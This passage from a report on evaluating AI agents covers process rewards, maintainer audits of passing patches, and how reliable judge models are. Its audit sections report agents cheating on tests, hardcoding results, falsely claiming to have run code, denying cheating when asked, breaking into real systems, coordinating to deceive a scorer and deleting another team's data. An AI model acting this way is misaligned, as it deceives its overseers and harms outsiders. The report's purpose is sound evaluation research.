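Each experiment compared its method with training on the final result alone. These are some of the success rates:

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) and task | Final result only | With process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 billion, household tasks | 72.8% | 91.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 billion, online shopping | 56.8% | 75.6% |
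| Han and colleagues | 4 billion, fixing bugs | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| Han and colleagues | 30 billion, fixing bugs | 61.1% | 63.5% |
| Tian and colleagues | 4 billion, two-search questions | 41.0% | 42.8% |
| Tian and colleagues | 3 billion, questions with two to four searches | 18.8% | 21.6% |

BEACON's gains are by far the largest. They come from training with only one random seed and testing on 128 runs. That is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for its 18.6-point gain over GRPO, but not to show that milestones are the best way to achieve such a gain. GiGPO, a rival method, compares what agents did when they reached the same situation and uses no milestones. It scored 86.1% on the household tasks, most of the way from GRPO's score to BEACON's.

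BEACON's most striking result is on long tasks, where success rose from 53.5% to 92.9%. These figures are the same as those for fetching two objects, one of the benchmark's six task types, so they probably come from a few dozen test runs.

The choice of milestones mattered. When Wang and colleagues cut runs at five random points instead of at milestones, the success rate on household tasks was 74.2%, about the same as GRPO's. With half of the real milestones removed, it was still 82.8%. Success also fell, to 71.8%, when every action leading up to a milestone earned the same reward. The researchers had to write a milestone detector for each environment, which is much easier for an event like "the agent picked up the egg" than for most office work.

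The gains in coding are about a dozen more bugs fixed out of 500. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on test results alone made it worse than it was at the start (37.8%), so part of the rubric's benefit for that model was preventing this decline. The rubric also cut tokens per bug by about 10%.

Han and colleagues got better results from the same process reward model by using it during runs. The 30-billion-parameter agent proposed several actions at each step, and the reward model picked one before the agent acted in the environment. The success rate rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts and choosing among them reached 69.9% and took three times as many actions in the environment.

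In all six comparisons, ARCO beat the best agent trained only on final answers by 1.4 to 2.8 points, or 7 to 14 questions out of 500. Tian and colleagues chose each method's best saved version using the same questions they reported its score on, which inflates all the results somewhat. Results for the other methods they tested show that adding a process score to training doesn't reliably help, even when the score seems sensible. An agent trained with a step scorer that did not change during training never beat the best agent trained only on final answers. Training on rubrics for whole runs, graded by a fixed judge model, did worse than training only on final answers in five of six comparisons.

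### Training on the end state alone

In 2026, Li and colleagues at Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, without any process rewards. They used only ThinkingBox's pass-or-fail check of the final records, on 187 tasks that were not in the benchmark. The model's single-run success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%.

Reliability also improved. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that the number of tasks the model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107 out of 507. Li and colleagues' figure for the untrained model works out to about 55 tasks instead of 38, but 107 is still nearly double that.

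Kundu and Milletari give the example of a traveler who wants to exchange a suite for a cheaper room on a $1,450 booking. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunding money and marking the request as solved. After training, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20.

So an outcome reward can teach good conduct, as long as misconduct changes the outcome. Here, breaking the rule left the wrong room in the database. The same reward would do little to stop an agent from lying about its work, because ThinkingBox rarely checks for that.

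Training on outcomes also requires some successes to learn from. Li and colleagues chose tasks that the untrained model had an estimated 8% to 90% chance of solving. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 5.7% to 13.3% overall, but only from 1.2% to 2.4% on the bank's tasks. Process rewards should help most where success is this rare, and BEACON's results fit that. Wang and colleagues' smaller model solved only 0.7% of a set of simulated science tasks before training. Training on the final result alone raised this to 21.1%, and BEACON raised it to 45.3%. But outcome rewards can also work with few early successes, and they raised the same model from 4.1% to 72.8% on the household tasks.

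The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried process reward models for its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek explained that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. Labels from models were not good enough, and labeling by people would not scale. DeepSeek also warned that a model trained against a process reward model learns to exploit it, and that retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation and complexity.

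Steps are easier to define for agents, since each action is a natural unit, but judging whether a step is correct is harder, for the reasons above. In both settings, models can exploit the reward. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that process reward models learn from imperfect labels, so a model can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's systematic errors without reasoning any better. If the reward model penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may also learn to leave things out. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* therefore uses ordinary code to check each step, which avoids a learned grader but works only for properties that code can test.

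### Rewards that agents can farm

Rewarding progress can teach the wrong behavior even when every reward is accurate. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. Similarly, a coding agent that receives a reward of 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass could collect it repeatedly by breaking and repairing the same test.

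Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to prevent this in 1999, called potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every situation s a potential Φ(s), which estimates how close it is to the goal. Moving from situation s to situation s′ earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 1 and the potential is the share of tests that pass. If there are ten tests, repairing one earns 0.1 and breaking one costs 0.1, so going around in circles earns nothing.

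Over a whole run, the potentials of the situations in between cancel out, leaving the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every run ends with a potential of zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(start). This sum is the same for every run from that starting point, so the extra rewards can't change which policy, or way of acting, is best, though they can help the agent learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that an extra reward of any other form will change the best policy in some environments.

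Potential-based shaping requires the potential to be zero at the end of every run, so an agent that stops with nine of ten tests passing loses the 0.9 it earned along the way. With partial credit, the agent keeps that reward. It can therefore earn more by always stopping at five of six milestones (0.83) than by finishing 70% of its runs and reaching no milestones in the rest (0.70).

BEACON's milestone rewards break the condition, since the agent keeps them even when a run fails. This may be harmless as long as the final result also counts. When Wang and colleagues removed the credit for the final result, success on the household tasks fell to 23.4%, compared with 72.8% from outcome rewards alone. They explain that milestone rewards can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but later cause the task to fail. On the shopping tasks, where milestones lead more directly to the right purchase,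 the agent still succeeded 67.9% of the time.

Han and colleagues' formula protects the final result better, but not completely. Suppose again that w is 0.8. An agent that passes the tests in 60% of runs, with an average rubric score of 0.3, earns 0.54 on average. If it passes in only 50% of runs but raises its average rubric score to 0.9, it earns 0.58. Every success still earns more than every failure, but the agent can raise its average reward by looking more disciplined, even if it fails more often.

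ARCO takes a different approach that comes close to solving the problem. If the step scores in every run added up exactly to the final reward, an agent could gain nothing extra by collecting them. But training only pushes the scores toward that sum, and the agent may find actions that the reward model overrates. Continuing to train the reward model on new runs should correct some of these errors, which may be why ARCO did better than the fixed step scorer.

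### Useful rewards can be poor measurements

When training on a process score produces a better agent, the gain shows only that the score pushed that agent in a useful direction, on average, during that training. It doesn't show that the score measures the quality of the process. Tian and colleagues tested how well ARCO's step scores separated runs that ended with right answers from runs that ended with wrong ones, by taking one run of each kind and checking which scored higher. For the final action, the successful run scored higher 82% to 87% of the time. For searches, it scored higher only 58% to 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

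This is partly because requiring the scores to add up to the final reward leaves open how to divide the credit among the steps. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 meet the requirement as well as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 do. The search scores could still be right despite their weak link to success, since a sensible search can come before a wrong answer. But an evaluator who wanted to know whether an agent searches well couldn't rely on ARCO's success in training as evidence. The size of the reward model also made little difference to the quality of the trained agent. The agent scored 42.8% on the two-search questions when trained with a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and 42.0% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

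Training can also hide scoring errors that would ruin a measurement. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each task, so if a judge scores every run of one task 0.3 too high, the error doesn't affect what the agent learns. In an evaluation, the same error could push an agent's score over a pass mark or a capability threshold, or make a hard task look easy.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, offer better evidence that a process score can carry information the outcome doesn't. They compute their score from a coding agent's event log, without a judge model. The score rises when the agent narrows its search to fewer files, does what it said it would do and tries something different after an error. They trained copies of a model to imitate 1,024 runs each. All the runs had passed their tests, so an outcome score would have rated them equally. The copy that imitated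 runs with high process scores fixed more bugs than copies that imitated runs with low scores or randomly chosen runs.

Part of that benefit may have come from leaving out very bad runs. In the low-scoring set, 64.3% of runs had an obvious fault, such as an endlessly repeated command, compared with 1.0% in the high-scoring set. The score also predicts success across a larger collection, where agents solved 54.1% of tasks in the lowest-scoring tenth of runs and 86.9% in the highest-scoring tenth. But the researchers had kept only measures that tended to rank successful runs above failed ones, so this agreement is partly a result of how they chose the measures. They also rejected one measure that passed their numerical tests, because 99.9% of the thousand runs it ranked highest would have shown the same pattern of behavior.

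An accurate measurement can also make a bad reward. A grader that wrongly passes one run in 1,000 is accurate enough for most evaluations. But if that pass came from a trick the agent can repeat, reinforcement learning will reward the trick whenever the agent uses it, and the agent may end up using it in most runs.

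## Audits of runs that passed

A benchmark that passes bad runs makes an agent look better than it is, and the scores alone can't show by how much. Researchers have therefore re-examined runs that were scored as successes. Some checked whether the work was good enough to use, and others read the transcripts to see how the agents did it.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software bugs from 12 open-source projects. An agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and succeeds if the changed program passes automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer would also have to approve the patch before merging it into the code.

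In a study from March 2026, METR had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the bugs. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. They were written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and it didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

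The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and divided the AI results by it, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets a corrected rate of 50%. On average, the corrected merge rate was 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the bugs, while the maintainers would have merged patches for about 23%, or 34% after the correction.

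The correction adds uncertainty that METR's margin of error leaves out. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could easily be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the gap too wide. On the other hand, METR deleted the agents' leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the agents. The gap is probably real, but its exact size is unclear.

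METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, without sending them for review. To check that this was fair, it showed the maintainers 31 such patches for 27 bugs, and found only one bug for which a good patch had failed the tests.

To check whether the maintainers were just fussy about finishing touches, METR also tried a pass mark based on their ratings of how close each patch was to being mergeable. It set the mark at 80% of the way there, which about 85% of the human patches reached. The results hardly changed, and the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

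### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Some patches fixed the bug but broke something else, and others didn't fix the bug at all, even though they had passed the tests.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the bug. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models.

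How much these rejections matter depends on what the score is used for. A company that wants to merge patches without rewriting them should care about every rejection. Someone who wants to know whether a model can write a working cyberattack should care about the patches rejected because they didn't work, but not those rejected for style, since an attacker's code doesn't have to follow a style guide.

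METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer would usually read the maintainer's comments and revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality complaints. The models in the study are now well behind the best ones, which may have a smaller gap.

The evidence on how the gap changes over time is weak. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points per year with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

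### Fifty minutes or eight

METR also used both sets of results to estimate the models' 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

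Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about six times longer according to the tests than according to the maintainers. GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last when the maintainers judge the work.

A moderate gap in success rates can produce a large gap in horizons, where an agent's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent's success rate falls by eight percentage points each time the task length doubles. If a stricter reviewer lowers its success rate by 24 points at every length, its horizon halves three times, to one-eighth of its original length.

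The difference shown in the table is probably too large. METR fitted the second column to the maintainers' yes-or-no decisions and mentions no correction for the 32% of human patches they rejected. The bugs' fix times also span a narrow range and are rough estimates, such as "15 minutes to an hour", so METR had to extend its curves beyond the data. METR stands by its finding that tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but not by any trend. Its confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months.

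### The earlier study

METR had run a smaller version of this study in August 2025. In its *Research Update*, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found that none was ready to merge.

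Eleven of the 15 patches had failed the tests, so "none out of 15" sounds worse than it is. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original tasks took. A passing but unfinished patch might therefore still save a developer much of the work.

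The 2026 study is more convincing because it used real maintainers, five models and many more patches. It asked reviewers to ignore missing tests, the only fault that all four passing patches in the 2025 study shared, so the gap might have been wider under the projects' normal rules.

In several of the 2025 runs, the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded these runs. A reviewer who sees only the finished code can't always tell whether the agent solved the problem or copied the answer.

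### How agents reached their answers

Auditing a run requires reading its transcript. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, collected 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. For the most detailed part of their audit, they had a language model search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for a list of behaviors, such as taking shortcuts and violating instructions. They then checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand.

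On AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, agents found the benchmark's own answers online in eight cases. Other agents guessed from common patterns instead of searching, and some scored higher as a result. On two benchmarks of scientific work, several agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

The transcripts also showed large differences between failures. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's card details.

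Some problems were not the agent's fault. In about 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The researchers also discovered that an agent supplied with an airline benchmark had real test questions among its worked examples, so they had to throw away the results of runs they had already paid for.

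Agents that checked their answers, for example by writing tests or comparing sources, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't prove that checking helped, because answers may be easier to check on easy tasks. But it is a reason to record whether an agent checks its work, which the final score doesn't show.

Gritta and colleagues looked more closely at far fewer runs, applying checklists like the one for the Formula 1 question to 20 research tasks, 15 from the GAIA benchmark and five they wrote themselves. On the GAIA tasks, o3-mini got six answers right and GPT-4.1-mini got five. But o3-mini's weighted compliance score was only 44 out of 100, compared with 70 for GPT-4.1-mini.

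Some agents skipped steps. They read a paper's abstract instead of the paper, took an answer from a caption without analyzing the picture, or didn't double-check a result when told to. Others invented steps, pretending to have run code or read a website. An invented calculation can still give the right answer, but the user would wrongly believe that a program had checked it.

Twenty tasks can show that these faults exist, but not how common they are. Some agents had also found leaked GAIA answers online, so Gritta and colleagues added their own tasks. Both studies relied on judge models to read the transcripts, so their results depend on how accurate the judges were.

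### How often agents cheat

The audit with the most alarming result comes from the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and audited every transcript. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Without the cheated passes, the success rate was 26.1%. Models searched the web for published solutions or read the answer from files belonging to the test system. (Despite the title, one model didn't cheat under these instructions.)

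A model's unaided success rate could be anywhere between the two figures, because a model that looked up a solution might have been able to work it out. The only way to find out is to rerun those tasks with the shortcut removed.

Earlier audits of hacking tests had found far less cheating. According to Kouremetis, the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of transcripts, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful ones. These percentages aren't directly comparable, and it is the share of successes that shows how far to trust a pass rate. If an agent passes 10 of 100 runs and cheats in five of the passes, it has cheated in 5% of its runs but in half of its successes.

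The AI Security Institute checked five models for cheating in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. The institute's staff check transcripts before publishing capability results so that cheating doesn't inflate the scores.

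In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its cheating test covers 20 models and measures how often each one cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

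Faisal (2026) reports more of the results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, although the newer model's confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

These are good signs for particular developers, but they don't show that AI models in general are cheating less. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had concluded that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. Both could be right, because newer models may cheat less often on everyday tasks while the remaining cheating becomes harder to detect. Missed cheating would also make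 the measured rates too low.

The rates depend heavily on what counts as cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts both skipping verification steps and tampering with the code that grades the task. Gray Swan also counts crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

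| Audit | Models and tasks | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Kouremetis | 22 models, 23 hacking tasks | 37.1% of passes |
| AI Security Institute | 5 models, hacking tasks | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 13 models, multi-step tasks with tools | 0% to 13.9% |
| Gray Swan | 20 models, 25 ordinary scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but also sells private ones to AI developers. It doesn't publish its test questions, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them but harder for outsiders to check whether the scenarios are fair.

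### Harm outside the test

Agents being tested have also harmed, or tried to harm, people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the environment was real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

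In a hacking test, the agent usually has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in the target system. The score depends on whether the agent finds it, so breaking into a stranger's computer on the way doesn't lower the score and might even help. Comparing records before and after the run, as ThinkingBox does, wouldn't catch the break-in either, because those checks cover only the test's own records, not the stranger's computer.

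In August, the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents built on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions in ten of 122 test runs, according to *美国两大顶尖AI又被曝严重风险隐患* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 红星新闻. These included writing malicious code and inventing identities. OpenAI disclosed further incidents of its own the same day, and *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one agent had broken into a real website.

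In an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's scorer. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed that it was involved.

Evaluators can test for this behavior without putting anyone at risk. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which language models played every part of the outside world. The institute tested whether an agent would attack targets it had no permission to touch, for example by slipping malicious code into software that other people install. Constantin (2026) puts the rate of such attacks at 29.2% in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of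 UK AISI simulations*. The institute reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

The institute had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the public version should carry out fewer of them. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a low cheating rate makes an agent safe. Gray Swan's 0.8% figure comes from testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on ordinary tasks. Running both tests on both versions would be useful.

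### Forbidden acts and prescribed paths

Scoring conduct as well as results could help, but process rules, like milestones, can penalize good solutions that nobody expected. GPT-4.1 lost points on the Formula 1 question for adding numbers without a code tool. An agent could also lose points for finding a better source than the one the checklist named.

Gritta and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They want checklists to allow "flexible paths to the answer", which they call a tricky balancing act. They recommend looking more closely whenever accuracy and compliance don't match, since the agent may have cheated, the checklist may be wrong, or the agent may have discovered a new method. This is sensible, but an expert has to settle each case.

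Another approach is to list what an agent must not do and allow everything else. The AI Security Institute defines cheating in roughly this way, as going outside the scope of a task or breaking the rules of the test. Under this definition, an agent may break into the target through a flaw the target's designers missed, but it cheats if it uses the same flaw to attack the computer running the test.

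Under this approach, the code item on the Formula 1 checklist could test whether the agent claimed to have run code when it hadn't, rather than whether it used a code tool. GPT-4.1 would keep its points for the correct sum, and o3-mini would still lose points for the false claim. The two rules for the pipeline agent already work this way. An agent that repairs the import script before looking at any orders breaks neither rule, though it might miss a milestone.

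Many required steps can be reworded as conditional prohibitions. For example, "verify the customer's identity" can become "never refund a customer whose identity you haven't verified". The agent can then do everything else in any order, and it doesn't have to verify a customer who only asks about opening hours.

Some steps matter even though skipping them usually does no visible harm. Medicine requires routine checks, for example, because of the rare patient for whom they matter. In such fields, it makes sense to prescribe a procedure, at least for the steps that experts agree on. An agent that finds a better procedure should propose it before using it on patients.

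Lists of forbidden acts also have gaps. Kouremetis tested whether models would obey such a list. One version of the instructions told them to solve the task legitimately and not search the internet for the answer. A stricter version listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under instructions meant to stop them. The models that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the test system.

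An explicit list helps a lot, but evaluators still need to check whether agents obey it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes this easier by planting loopholes in coding tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a human or judge model reading the transcript. But an agent might find a different loophole, which the program would not detect. Efroni also tests whether a warning about some kinds of cheating prevents other kinds that it doesn't mention.

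The Claude models that broke into strangers' computers had been told that everything around them was simulated, which may explain why they did it. But *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the AI Security Institute replayed its own incident, telling Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. A scorer can mark the run as a failure because the target was out of bounds, without determining what the agent believed, though that belief matters for deciding how to retrain it.

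## How reliable judgments of the process are

Audits of agent runs mostly rely on judge models. Their scores can be wrong because the judge misreads the transcript or because the transcript doesn't show what drove the agent's actions.

### Comparing judges with people

Researchers usually test a judge by having people label a sample of runs and comparing the judge's verdicts with theirs. Precision is the share of the runs the judge passed that people also passed. Recall is the share of the runs people passed that the judge also passed. A lenient judge tends to have high recall and low precision, and a strict one the reverse.

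Simple agreement can mislead when nearly all runs deserve the same verdict. One of the judges in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, checks whether the simulated user in each run behaved properly. A person passed 90 of 100 runs, and the judge agreed with that person on 77. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
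| Person passes | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Person fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Precision is 73/79, or 92%, and recall is 73/90, or 81%. Both sound respectable, but a judge that passed every run without reading it would have agreed with the person 90 times. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

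If the judge had assigned its 79 passes at random, it and the person would both have passed 0.90 × 0.79 = 71.1% of runs and both failed 0.10 × 0.21 = 2.1%, so chance agreement is 0.732. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.77 − 0.732)/(1 − 0.732), or 0.14. The judge caught only four of the ten bad runs.

People also disagree with one another. Three annotators who labeled the agents' own work in *MM-ToolSandBox* agreed 89.3% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.78. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 88.4% agreement between annotators on 931 runs by phone agents. A judge that matches a person's verdicts 89% of the time therefore agrees with that person about as often as a second person would.

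### Judges of web agents

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 runs by web agents built on four models. Experts reviewed every run and answered three questions: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it went around in circles. The researchers then compared 12 judges, as well as the benchmarks' own automatic rules, with the experts' verdicts on success. These are some of the results:

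| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |

No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts. The rules were right more often when they passed a run, but they missed 44% of the real successes. One rule had "Acadia National Park" as its reference answer and rejected a full sentence naming the same park.

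These errors can change which agent ranks higher. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the experts passed 42.3% of GPT-4o's runs and 33.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's, but Qwen2.5-VL scored higher under both the rules and the GPT-4o judge.

Judging conduct was much harder than judging success. When a judge built on GPT-4o mini flagged a run for side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. By these figures, side effects occurred in fewer than one run in ten, and high precision is difficult when the fault is rare. Serious misconduct is usually rare too, so evaluators looking for it have the same problem.

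Newer judges that are asked more specific questions agree with humans much more closely. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that adapt to a user's preferences, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria over 100 runs (kappa 0.89). *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, which gives its judge a written list of subgoals, reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, although it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Specific criteria probably help, but the tasks and models also changed between these studies, so it isn't clear how much.

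Individual actions are harder to label than subgoals. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested 20 models on human-labeled steps and found that the models may lean toward positive labels and struggle to recognize neutral steps. They could, for example, fail to recognize the pipeline agent's fruitless search of the logs as neutral.

### Planted faults

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in runs instead of collecting human labels. A script handled simulated refund requests correctly, and a program then made copies of its runs with one fault each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged.

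A judge with 14 billion parameters, given only the customer's request and the final reply, could not detect faults of those four types. It flagged between 34% and 76% of them, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the clean runs. A smaller model with the same instructions had a recall of 99%, but it was useless as a judge because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including nearly all the clean ones.

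A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, a judge with that rate would be right about only 55% of the runs it flagged.

The step-checking judge was also bad at comparing the final reply with the evidence. In 50 runs, the program had added an invented promise to the reply, using one of four sentences. The judge caught one of these sentences, an apology with a voucher, in all eight runs that contained it, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. In one case, the agent told the customer it had canceled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

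Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 requests itself, and an automatic checker found faults in 13 of these runs, all of them early stops. In a later round of tests, the step-checking judge caught six of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The judge may have overlooked mistakes it would make itself, since the same model produced and judged the runs, but 13 runs are too few to tell.

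### Long transcripts and difficult work

The refund script took six steps, but a long agent run can take thousands, so even a small error rate adds up. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of good steps, independently of one another, it will flag at least one step in 87% of 200-step runs that contain no violations. An evaluator who disqualifies runs for any violation would have to throw out most of the good ones or have people check the flags.

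Whether a step is right or wrong depends on its context, so *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, gives the judge the whole run in one request, even when the run has hundreds of steps. For each step, the judge decides which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the agent made progress toward it.

Giving a judge more material can also make it less precise. When Lù and colleagues gave the GPT-4o mini judge both a screenshot of the final web page and a text version of the page's structure, its precision in identifying successful runs was 62.1%, slightly lower than with the screenshot alone (64.5%). *BabelJudge* (2026) lists other errors to test for when a judge compares two runs, including preferring the longer run whether or not the extra steps helped, and overlooking calls to tools that don't exist.

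Some work is hard to judge because it is hard to do. A judge that couldn't repair a data pipeline can still notice that an agent switched off a check without permission, but it is much less likely to notice a subtle flaw in a proof it couldn't have written. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li et al., 2026) tested whether models could tell correct mathematical runs from incorrect ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were all less than 65% accurate, and finding the first wrong step was even harder.

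Current models are better at mathematics than those three, but so are the agents they would have to judge. A direct test would compare a judge's accuracy on tasks it can solve with its accuracy on tasks it can't. This test matters most for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, because they often involve the strongest model available, and no stronger model exists to judge it.

### Knowing how the run ended

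People tend to judge a surgeon's decision more harshly if the patient died, even when the surgeon could not have predicted the death. Psychologists call this outcome bias. If a judge model's input shows that the dashboard ended up correct, the model might similarly fail to penalize the pipeline agent for switching off the validation check.

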